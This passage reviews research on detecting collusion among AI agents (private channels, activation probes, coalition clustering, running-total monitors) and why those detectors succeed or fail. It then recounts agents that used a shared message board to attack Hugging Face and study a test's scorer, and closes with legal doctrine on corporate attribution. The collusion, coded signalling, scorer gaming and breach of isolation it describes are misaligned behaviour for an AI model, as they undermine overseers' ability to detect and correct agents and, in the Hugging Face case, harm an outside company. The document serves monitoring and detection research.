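The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence. If the private channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. For 15 or more, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Nakamura and colleagues also found no reliable gain from the channel alone in their own test. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The collusion rating did rise reliably, by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

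The channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote than on what they did. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often choose innocent actions. One model's agents gained little even when they were told to collude and given first pick of the tasks. They had better choices available but didn't take them.

Even the rise in the rating is hard to interpret. On one version of the scale, a rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so part of the rise may come from pairs sensibly dividing up work. In one private-channel message, an agent says which task it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. They did check the model's ratings against those of three people who read 36 transcripts.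 On the simplest question, whether collusion occurred, the model agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did.

The researchers increased the number of runs for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, from 10 to 50 and found that the private channel alone raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They call this result exploratory because they picked the model after its first runs showed a large effect.

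A plan that makes no difference isn't steering, but an operator would still want to know about it because the next one might succeed. She would learn more by comparing the agents' messages with their actions than by looking at either alone.

In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents to collude, then had a monitor read the private channel and report on the public channel any deals about tasks. Over 40 matched runs, the pairs' average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Much of their advantage seems to have depended on the other agents not knowing about the deals.

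### Agents whose internal states vary together

All these measures assume that the investigator already knows which agents might form the coalition. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, try to find coalitions by looking for agents whose activations vary together. They record each agent's activations over many runs and estimate the *mutual information* between every two agents:

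I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is uncertainty, as in transfer entropy, and I(X; Y) is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. Unlike transfer entropy, I(X; Y) is the same in both directions.

The estimates form a network in which a line of some strength joins every two agents. The method looks for the place where this network is easiest to cut in two. A search for the weakest set of lines would often just split off one loosely connected agent, so the method penalises lopsided cuts:

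Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the lines between A and B, and vol(A) adds up the strengths of all the lines attached to each agent in A. Suppose there are four agents, and the mutual information is 0.9 between agents 1 and 2, 0.9 between agents 3 and 4, and 0.1 between every other pair.

| Split | Cut | Ncut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
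| 1 against 2, 3 and 4 | 1.1 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 | 2.0 | 1.82 |

The first split is the best. Larger groups have too many splits to check, so Berg and colleagues use an approximation based on a matrix called the normalised Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

M is the table of mutual information, D has each agent's total on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers that multiplying by L only rescales, and the scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue gives each agent a number. Agents with positive numbers go on one side of the split and those with negative numbers on the other. In the example, the numbers are proportional to 1, 1, −1 and −1, which again gives the best split.

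The method always splits the group in two, even when there are no coalitions. Berg and colleagues therefore divide the average mutual information within the two sides by the average between them. The ratio is 9 in the example, and a ratio near 1 means the split is probably not meaningful.

One test of the method used twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The networks earned rewards for making the same choices as their group and their partner. The first cut kept every group whole in four of five runs, and further cuts found all six pairs in every run. In another experiment, two agents swapped groups during training. The rewards dipped and then recovered, leaving no lasting sign of the swap, but the method found the new groups in all five runs.

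A control experiment by Berg and colleagues shows how such results can be misread. They trained twelve other networks separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules. Networks with the same rule agreed 98 per cent of the time, and a method that compared only their behaviour found three groups, although no network had interacted with another. When each network received its own random inputs, the ratio was 1.01 and the spectral method found none of the groups. When all the networks received the same inputs, the three groups reappeared in the mutual information. Shared inputs can therefore make separate networks seem to influence each other, just as the trade newsletter makes the secretary seem to influence the treasurer.

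The earlier experiments didn't rule out shared inputs as the explanation. Networks in the same group received a common signal that other groups didn't, and partners shared a second one, so their activations would probably have varied together even if none had adapted to the others. Real teams have the same problem, because agents that discuss a case all read the same discussion. An investigator can't give each agent unrelated inputs without ending the collaboration she wants to study.

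Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single language model as it read about four people. In all five sets of prompts, the method recovered the teams described in the text. When the text named two teams but described people working across them, the method grouped people by named team. The experiment tested how one model represents a description, not how agents interact, but if an operator's prompts assign agents to named teams, the method might return those teams and miss which agents are actually working together.

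The method compares agents only in pairs, so it would also miss the two members who instruct a third with a pair of coins. Agents can have closely related activations for legitimate reasons, such as when one checks the other's work. Berg and colleagues recommend the method for deciding which groups to examine further, not as a detector of collusion or intent.

### Near-perfect scores

A more direct way to detect collusion is to use a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from examples to tell two kinds of activations apart, here those of colluding and honest agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for testing such probes. Its core consists of 50 scenarios in which committees deliberate, sometimes with members instructed to collude. A probe scores each agent, and a formula combines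 the scores into a group score. Rose and colleagues then tested the detectors on different tasks without retraining them, including a card game in which colluders passed coded signals.

They report results as an *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On the card game, the best detector for each of four language models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Reading the conversation worked much less well. Even with labelled examples from the committee scenarios, a strong language model caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

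Because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding, a detector has to consider many possible coalitions. Five agents can form 26 coalitions of two or more. For each coalition, Rose and colleagues divide the probability of the scores if that coalition is colluding by their probability if nobody is, then take either the highest ratio or an average. They know of no formula that is best for every coalition size and signal strength, and none came first in all their tests. An operator would have to choose one without knowing which would work best on her agents.

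Rose and colleagues also tried the detectors on agents that had begun to collude without being instructed to. In one set of 229 colluding episodes, the agents put their coordination into words in only two, so a detector that didn't depend on the transcript would be especially useful. But the probes transferred only partly to these agents, and may have learned something specific to agents with instructions.

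### Agents that refuse to collude

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested whether probes detect collusion or only the instruction to collude. In earlier tests, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it.

Their main benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions, based on NARCBench's 50 scenarios. Three to eight agents discuss a case in public for four rounds, then vote between the option the evidence supports and a target option. In some discussions, one or more agents receive a private instruction to steer the group towards the target unnoticed. In others, agents receive the same instruction with a note that they have decided not to go along, and they refuse in the private channel. The benchmark also includes agents that coordinate in private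 for honest reasons and agents that openly prefer the target.

The NARCBench recipe did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers and the other innocent groups as negative examples, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the model's input also included the refusers' note, so the probe could have been detecting an instruction without a note. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

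The size of this fall varied. The AUROC fell to 0.75 on a second task, in which agents review computer code, and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other language models. So the instruction accounted for most, but not all, of the result. One weakness of the test is that a probe may do badly without the instruction simply because it has never seen such inputs.

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. By a broad definition, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't rely on the instruction, since every agent received it. When used to tell the original colluders from the refusers, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 with the full context and 0.73 without the instruction. It lost less accuracy than the other probe, so unfamiliar inputs can't fully explain the other probe's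 fall to 0.61.

They also tested the opposite case, agents with a collusive goal but no instruction to collude. They trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and a comparison copy on honest coordinators' replies. All copies then received the same honest prompts. In a pilot, agents trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96 per cent of the time, and the comparison agents never did.

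| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers as innocent | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined and who refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Trained-in collusive goal and honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The last row suggests that the probes don't respond only to the text of an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman's interpretation is that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal the agent hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from, and that the agent's decision to act contributes less to the signal. The comparison copy doesn't rule out that the probes may instead have detected some trace the colluders' writing style left during training.

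An experiment on the activations gives some support to their view. When the researchers erased the pattern the probe detects while colluders were writing, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41 to 26 per cent. Erasing a random pattern didn't lower the share. Adding the probe's pattern to refusers didn't make them collude, so the pattern seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it alone.

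The difference between an instruction and a decision matters when an operator is choosing how to respond to a flagged agent. A probe that detects instructions is useful if someone may have instructed an agent without the operator's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the agent obeyed. In the committee case, proof that V had offered a member money likewise wouldn't show whether he took it.

### Why the vote must come last

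Scoring detectors after the agents have voted can also make almost any detector look good. Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt at collusion as successful if every colluder votes for the target, so after the vote, a rule that flags any discussion with a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without examining how the agents arrived at their votes. Before the vote, the rule catches nothing, and language models that read the discussion fall from 0.97 to 0.67. According to Mohsin and Rahman, NARCBench's core scenarios have the same flaw because its detectors score them after the vote.

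An investigator could make this mistake with the purchasing committee by labelling every expensive win for V as steering. The list of awards would then be enough to "detect" every case, including wins that resulted from honest advice about pumps. Mohsin and Rahman avoid the error by scoring every attempt before the vote, including attempts that later fail.

Under these conditions, the text often contains little evidence of collusion. In 57 per cent of attempts on the committee task, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a detector that was given every member's public position in every round. At a *false-alarm rate* of 1 per cent, meaning one innocent discussion flagged in a hundred, it caught 5 per cent of attempts. Their probe with refusers as innocent examples caught 86 per cent at the same rate, but it used activations that carried the instruction.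 Its higher catch rate is therefore weak evidence about how well the text detectors analyse what they are given.

The probe trained on free choices caught at most 45 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and adding more examples of agents that joined didn't help. Suppose an operator uses it on 10,000 discussions, of which 100 involve collusion. It would catch at most 45 of those and flag 99 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be right, even though the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.91 on whole discussions.

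The results for agents with trained-in goals show even more clearly why an AUROC isn't enough. With the alarm threshold from the main benchmark, the probe that had scored 0.995 flagged every discussion with these agents, but also 21 per cent of those with the honestly trained copy and 28 per cent of those with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms on either, but caught only 14 per cent of the discussions with agents that had trained-in goals.

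All these results come from simulated tasks and fairly small models, and one person wrote all the instructions and all the code-review scenarios. On published examples of agents that colluded openly without being told to, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple count of words reached 0.89 because the agents said what they were doing.

### Naming the suspects

A high group score doesn't say which agents to investigate. *Scan statistics*, which originally served to find unusual regions on a map, address this by searching for the subgroup that stands out most. Mohsin and Rahman apply one to the probe scores of individual agents. For a possible coalition C and the remaining agents R, it is

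S(C) = (average score of C − average score of R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|)

where |C| and |R| are the numbers of agents. The bottom of the fraction allows for the fact that averages over few agents vary more. The suspects are the coalition with the highest S.

For example, five agents might have scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.1, 2.7 and 0.1, on a scale where honest messages average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. There are 30 possible coalitions of one to four suspects. But for each coalition size, the agents with the highest scores give the highest S, so only four coalitions need checking.

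| Suspects | Their average | Average of the rest | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 3.10 | 0.73 | 2.12 |
| Agents 2 and 4 | 2.90 | 0.07 | 3.10 |
| Agents 1, 2 and 4 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.19 |
| Agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 1.53 | −0.10 | 1.45 |

The scan flags agents 2 and 4. The investigator has to allow for the number of coalitions she compared, as with the 84 possible trios on the purchasing committee. If honest scores were independent and followed a normal distribution, a coalition she had chosen beforehand would reach 3.10 about once in 1,000 discussions. With 30 coalitions, the chance that at least one reaches 3.10 is at most about 3 per cent. In practice, she would set the threshold by running the scan on discussions she knows to be honest.

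The likelihood ratio from Rose and colleagues' theory also points to agents 2 and 4. Suppose colluders' scores average 3, with the same standard deviation as honest agents' scores. The five scores are then about 4,400 times as probable if agents 2 and 4 are colluding as if nobody is. An investigator with no particular suspects would average the ratio over all 26 possible coalitions of two or more agents, which lowers it to about 180.

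In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, the scan identified exactly the right agents before the vote. But it used scores from the probe that mostly detects the instruction, so it was largely identifying which agents had received one. As an alarm, the scan did worse than the highest individual score, catching 76 per cent of attempts instead of 86. Its advantage is that it can identify several suspects even when their number is unknown.

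An operator may prefer to raise the alarm while the agents are still talking. A monitor that checks after every message has many chances to be wrong, so a threshold that works for one check produces too many false alarms. Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that avoids this by keeping a running total. The total starts at 1, and after each message the monitor multiplies it by how many times as probable the message's score is under collusion as without it. If nobody is colluding, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. With the alarm set at 100, five messages in a row with scores three times as probable under collusion would set it off, because they would bring the total from 1 to 243.

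This guarantee holds only if the operator knows how honest scores are distributed, and that distribution can change with the task. Mohsin and Rahman, who set their threshold differently, found that a threshold giving 1 per cent false alarms on committee discussions gave 2.5 per cent on code reviews, and one set on code reviews gave 4 per cent on committee discussions. They recommend resetting the threshold on honest examples of each new task.

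### One motive for 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The researchers hadn't planted any colluders among the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the AI evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research, tries to establish the agents' goals. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

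METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the test, "rather than stealing answer keys". Either goal could explain the attack, so the conclusion depends on what the agents believed. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, so they had little reason to steal them. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so information about the scorer mattered more to them than the answers did.

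The three investigators learned about this belief from the message board and from about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Investigators of human groups rarely have so much evidence of what the members were thinking. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the relevant communication.

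The motive belongs at most to the agents that took part. Saying that "OpenAI's agents" wanted to understand the scorer would attribute that motive to tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. We also can't assume that the other 500 or so agents on the board refused. Agents started and stopped at different times, and the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were participating in the attack. To count refusals, an investigator would need to know which agents had seen a request to join and were still running.

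Some agents also had more influence than others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 15 to 49 per cent. The coordinator doesn't seem to have imposed a goal of its own, since agents had begun discussing how to fool the scorer as soon as the board existed. Relative to the other agents' goals, it looks more like a leader than a steering subgroup, although all the agents on the board were departing from the tasks OpenAI had set.

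Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this put their own results at risk. This is the best evidence that the agents shared a goal, rather than each trying to pass its own test. The evidence is weaker because some that took this risk believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

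## How the law separates a company's purposes from its controllers'

A researcher who can't tell whose goal a group was serving can say so and wait for more data, but a court has to decide the case in front of it. Judges and legislators have therefore developed rules for deciding whose state of mind counts as a company's, separating a company from insiders who abuse it, and identifying people who control a company without admitting it. Lawyers use *attribution* to mean treating a person's act or knowledge as the company's own.

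### Whose state of mind counts

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. For most of the twentieth century, English courts looked for a company's state of mind in the few people who represented its "directing mind and will", usually the directors and perhaps some managers with full powers of their own. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted the defence because a shop manager was too junior to count as the company. This test suits a small firm whose owner makes every decision, but works badly for a large company that spreads its decisions among many people.

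In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council held that whose knowledge counts as a company's depends on the purpose of the statute. Koo, the chief investment officer of the Hong Kong fund manager Meridian, had used its funds to buy a large stake in a listed company without telling the board. New Zealand law required investors who knew they held such a stake to disclose it. The judges said that a court should normally start from the company's constitution and the ordinary law of agency, which covers people who act for others. If those rules would defeat the purpose of a statute, the court has to work out whose knowledge matters for that statute. Here, it was that of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority. Counting only the board's knowledge would have given an advantage to companies that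 supervised their staff badly.

The same reasoning can also limit liability. Lord Hoffmann, who wrote the judgment, gave the example of an employee who kills someone by driving a lorry recklessly. The company authorised him to drive, but that alone doesn't make it guilty of manslaughter.

American federal courts go much further. Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway's illegal rebates, they have treated the intent of an employee of any rank as the company's if he acted within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), businesses in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers that helped pay to attract conventions to the city. A Hilton purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that hadn't paid. His managers had told him not to take part, and he said he had acted out of personal annoyance with the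 supplier's representative. An appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction.

Under the collective-knowledge rule from the Bank of New England case, facts known to different employees can be combined to show that a bank had all the information it needed for its report, but employees' innocent aims can't be combined into a fraudulent one. The judges in that case treated wilfulness as a separate question and looked for evidence that the bank had been indifferent to its reporting duties. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims just by combining what its employees knew.

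### The United Kingdom's senior-manager rule

British law has moved towards the American position in two steps. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that since 26 December 2023, a company has been liable for an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to all criminal offences and came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026).

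A person's function determines whether he is a senior manager, whatever his title. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a person qualifies by playing a significant role in decisions about how to run the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or by actually managing such a part. The Tesco shop manager would probably still be too junior, since he ran one shop in a large chain.

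The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. According to an account on Mondaq, prosecutors needn't show that the organisation authorised or knew of the crime, as long as the act was of a type that such a manager would ordinarily carry out. Prosecutors can still use the older directing-mind rule instead. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns companies that having had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime is not a defence.

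Osborne Clarke point out that a company can be guilty even when it is the victim of its manager's crime. A conviction under section 250 may therefore be weak evidence of what the company as a whole was trying to do.

### Reading purpose from systems

The directing-mind, American and senior-manager rules all require finding a guilty individual. The legal scholar Elise Bant proposes looking instead at what a company regularly does, an approach that *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025) calls *systems intentionality*. On this view, a company shows its state of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices it adopts, which can include employees, other companies and software. Such systems resemble French's decision structures, but daily practice counts even where it departs from the official rules.

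Bant argues that a system of conduct is always deliberate in a general sense, because people set up systems to achieve something. A court should decide separately, from the features of the system, whether the company also intends a particular result. The court may also assume that the company knows the features its system needs to work, because otherwise its success would be a coincidence. If the company claims an accident, Bant would require the company to prove it.

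Her main example is a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe evidently means to bake a cake, even if the helper who beats the eggs believes that this will ruin it. If the cook produces pancakes instead, he may have made a mistake, but that becomes hard to believe if he makes pancakes every week and never changes the recipe. He can still show that it was a mistake if, for example, a relative admits to sabotaging the mixture.

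An investigator can use the same distinction. One secret act by an insider is weak evidence of a company's purpose, while a practice that the company teaches, rewards and leaves uncorrected is much stronger evidence. Managers may still not have noticed the practice's effects, so the investigator would want to know whether anyone had complained to them and how they responded.

Australia's highest court applied similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A private college offered courses that students could pay for with government loans. It removed safeguards against enrolling people who didn't understand what they were signing up for or weren't suited to the courses. According to Shepparton News, the college dropped the safeguards after recruiters complained that they were earning less. Many students incurred large debts for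 courses they never started, while the college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million. The court held that the college had acted unconscionably, or roughly, against good conscience.

Wills was the chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, for part of the time, the college's acting chief executive. The court found him liable too, but on the ground that he had been knowingly concerned in the college's conduct. That ground required evidence of what he knew, even after the finding about the college's system.

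How far the judges adopted Bant's model is debatable. Justice Gordon endorsed it and wrote that a corporate system is "a manifestation of corporate intentionality" (quoted by Macpherson Kelley). Justice Edelman reached a similar position in separate reasons. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporters of Gordon's reasoning, which would make four of the seven judges sympathetic to a systems approach. Bant says only that this support is arguable and that the court's endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case.

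Later rulings may settle how widely the model applies. In April 2026 a judge in Victoria approved it as a way to prove the state of mind needed for misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of public power. The source for this is the University of Western Australia's entry on *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), which is part of a record of Bant's own influence. Cheong argues that English courts have already begun to reason similarly when deciding whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people its subsidiary has harmed.

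In practice, it is difficult to decide which systems belong to the company. Edelman wrote of systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant objects that a company could then deny responsibility for a long-standing malpractice because its senior officers claimed not to have noticed it. She would also count practices that grew up without formal approval. A broad test like hers makes denial harder, but a coalition's private routine could then count as the company's purpose if the coalition kept it going for long enough.

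A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. The head of a company's northern division, which makes a third of its sales, forges safety certificates to win orders without the board's knowledge.

| Rule | Does her intent count as the company's? |
|---|---|
| Directing mind | Probably not, unless the board gave her full powers |
| Purpose-based rule in *Meridian* | It depends on the purpose of the law she broke |
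| American federal rule | Yes, if certificates were part of her job |
| Collective knowledge | The rule adds nothing, because she knows all the facts herself |
| United Kingdom's senior-manager rule | Probably yes, if certificates were part of her job |
| Systems intentionality | Only if the company's practices encouraged or tolerated forgery |

The company's conduct is the same in every row.

### When the company is the victim

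If an insider's knowledge automatically counted as the company's, an insider who stole from the company could claim that it had known about the theft. American courts prevent this with the *adverse-interest exception*, under which a company generally doesn't share the knowledge of an agent who is acting against it. In 2010 New York's highest court read the exception narrowly, holding that it applies only when the agent has completely abandoned the company's interests, as an embezzler does, and not when the fraud also benefited the company.

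The UK Supreme Court took a different approach in *Bilta (UK) Ltd (in Liquidation) v Nazir* (2015). Bilta's liquidators alleged that its two directors had used it in a tax fraud involving carbon credits. Bilta's trades created a debt to the tax authority, while the authority had to refund a slightly smaller sum to another company. The scheme ensured that Bilta couldn't pay its debt, which the liquidators put at more than £38 million. They sued the directors, and also a Swiss company and its chief executive, who had allegedly helped the directors. The Swiss company and its chief executive argued that Bilta couldn't sue over a crime it had itself committed.

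All seven judges rejected this defence. The UK Supreme Court explained in its summary that Bilta should count as a perpetrator of the fraud in a claim by the party it defrauded, but not in its claim against its own directors. Otherwise, the directors could use their own breach of duty to escape rules that exist to protect the company. Directors of an insolvent company must also consider its creditors, and that duty would be worthless if controlling the company excused a breach. Lord Neuberger suggested that lawyers stop calling this a "fraud exception", because a court must always ask whether attribution is appropriate for the claim in question.

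One of the two directors was Bilta's only shareholder, but that did not change the result. A company with a single controller had seemed a harder case in 2009, when the House of Lords decided *Stone & Rolls v Moore Stephens*. The liquidators of a company that had defrauded banks sued its auditors for failing to detect the fraud. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Corporate attribution*, the majority attributed the sole director's fraud to the company, so the claim failed. On this reasoning, there was nobody innocent inside the company for the auditors to warn.

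The Supreme Court largely put that case aside in *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019). A bank had paid out about $204 million on the instructions of a company's sole shareholder, who was taking the company's money. The judges held the bank liable but reduced the damages by a quarter for the company's own fault. They said no general rule attributes a controller's fraud to a one-person company whenever it sues an outsider. In the United States, many courts still apply a *sole-actor rule*, which removes the adverse-interest exception if the wrongdoer and the company are effectively the same.

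For predicting what Stone & Rolls would do, the company may have been only a front for its controller, in Pettit's sense. A court can still treat such a company as separate, because its creditors need protection even if it has no aims of its own.

### A company that can't conspire with itself

American law also has a doctrine that a company can't conspire with its own employees. A conspiracy needs at least two parties, and when employees act for their company, the law treats them and the company as one. In *Copperweld* (1984), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary.

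The Supreme Court looked past legal form in *American Needle* (2010). The National Football League's 32 teams had set up a single company to license their trademarks. The Court held that the teams could still conspire, because each remained an independent business with its own interests. An investigator would similarly ask whether the teams behave as one decision-maker or several.

American courts generally don't apply the doctrine to criminal conspiracy, and they have disagreed about whether it applies to civil-rights claims. Some courts also make an exception for employees who pursue a personal interest. Dismissing a conspiracy claim because all the defendants worked for one company is not a finding that they didn't collude. Three employees who secretly rig purchases for V would be a coalition in the ordinary sense whether or not the doctrine covered them.

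### Finding control that nobody declares

Some rules identify hidden controllers by patterns of influence, while others add up shareholdings. In the United Kingdom, a *shadow director* is someone whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. The definition sets no minimum shareholding and excludes people who only give professional advice. English judges have generally required the person to influence the whole board or at least a governing majority of it. They look for a pattern over time, since following one suggestion doesn't make directors accustomed to obeying.

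In *Secretary of State v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a person with real influence over a company's affairs can be a shadow director, even if he doesn't control every part of its business and the directors still exercise their own judgment. Messages and minutes can show whether the directors changed their minds when he intervened. An investigator could run the same check on any suspected leader. If supplier V gave orders to three of nine directors, V would probably not be a shadow director, even if those three usually decided the vote.

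The United Kingdom's Takeover Code adds together the votes of investors who are *acting in concert*, which means cooperating to gain or consolidate control of a company under an agreement or understanding, even an informal one. If their combined share reaches 30 per cent of the votes, they must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares. Three allies with 11 per cent each would cross this threshold, because they hold 33 per cent between them.

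The Takeover Panel, which enforces the Code, can infer an understanding from the circumstances. Useful evidence includes contacts before the purchases, shared financing and purchases that make sense only as part of a common plan. The Code also presumes that some people are acting in concert, such as companies in the same group, unless they show otherwise. But shareholders don't normally count as acting in concert just because they vote the same way on a resolution.

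American disclosure rules start at a much lower level. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report the holding publicly. Investors who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell the shares count as one, so two allies with 3 per cent each are over the limit. Investors seeking influence used to have ten calendar days to file an initial report. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, shortened this to five business days.

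A group doesn't need a written agreement, and courts accept circumstantial evidence. In 2008, the judge in *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund* found that two hedge funds had formed a group, based on their relationship, their contacts and the way their investments in the railway company CSX had moved together. The funds held both shares and contracts whose value followed the share price. In 2011 an appeals court sent the case back because the judge hadn't found precisely enough that the funds had joined forces over the shares they owned outright. Evidence of a common strategy wasn't enough without evidence that it covered those shares.

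| Rule | Threshold | What must link the people |
|---|---|---|
| UK shadow director | No fixed shareholding | The board regularly follows the person's instructions |
| UK Takeover Code | 30 per cent of votes together | An agreement or understanding to cooperate over control |
| US shareholder group | More than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares together | Acting together to acquire, hold or sell the shares |

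These percentages determine when people acquire legal duties, but how much influence those people have also depends on how widely the other shares are spread and who votes.

### *Meridian* through all three steps

Koo's secret purchase in *Meridian* was part of a plan to take over a listed New Zealand company, Euro-National Corporation. Koo and a colleague, Ng, worked with a New Zealand businessman and members of a Malaysian stockbroking firm. They needed NZ$18.2 million for a 49 per cent stake and intended to cover the cost from Euro-National's own assets once they controlled it, so they needed a loan until then.

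Koo and Ng got the money by disguising the loan as a share deal. They agreed in Meridian's name to buy Asian shares from Euro-National for $21 million and sell them back for slightly more. Euro-National didn't own the shares, and the people who claimed to act for it had no authority. Meridian paid on 30 October 1990 and was due to get its money back on 19 November. On 9 November the stockbrokers used $18.2 million to buy the stake.

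The court first had to decide what Meridian knew. Its board and managing director didn't know about the stake, but Koo did, and he had authority to trade. Under the purpose-based rule, his knowledge counted as Meridian's, so the company had breached its duty to disclose. The Privy Council therefore dismissed Meridian's appeal, even though Koo had wanted to hide the stake from his employer.

Separating Meridian's purpose from that of its two employees, Koo and Ng, requires different evidence. On its own, buying shares and reselling them at a small profit fits an investment company's ordinary goal. The supposed sale of shares that Euro-National didn't own, the concealment from the board and the use of the money point to the employees' own aims. The purchase meets the three conditions for steering, because Meridian would hardly have funded the raid without Koo and Ng, the purchase served their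 plan in departure from the company's mandate, and they hid it. The judges didn't know exactly how the two expected to share in the proceeds, so their personal gain is inferred from their part in the scheme.

If Meridian had sued the two men in an English court after *Bilta*, they probably couldn't have defended themselves by arguing that the company knew about the stake. The law would then have treated Meridian as knowing about it for the purpose of market disclosure, but not for excusing its employees.

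The last step is to identify who was trying to control Euro-National. The name on a purchase order would have been a poor guide, because the buyers worked through apparently respectable merchant bankers. The financing and the planned use of Euro-National's money linked the participants much more clearly. If the Takeover Code had applied, their common plan and 49 per cent stake would probably have obliged them to bid for the remaining shares.

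The buyers planned to capture Euro-National and held 49 per cent of its shares, but they never captured it. Its independent directors set conditions on the use of the company's money that the buyers couldn't meet, and the scheme collapsed.

### Why a verdict doesn't settle a company's goal

Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Meridian* that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that apply to it. A court can apply these rules without deciding whether companies are real agents. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez distinguishes describing a group as if it had intentions from declaring that others must treat it as if it did. Much legal attribution is of the second kind.

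Legislators and judges often choose such a declaration for its effects rather than to predict what the company will do next. The senior-manager rule gives companies a reason to watch powerful employees, and the collective-knowledge rule stops a bank from benefiting when its staff fail to share information. The result in *Bilta* is fair to creditors, who would otherwise lose money because the wrongdoers had controlled the company.

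In *Bilta*, whether the company counts as a perpetrator depends on who brings the claim. But the company's goal in the spring of 2009 can't depend on who later brings a claim, so an observer who wants to predict its trades needs one account of that goal that fits all of them.

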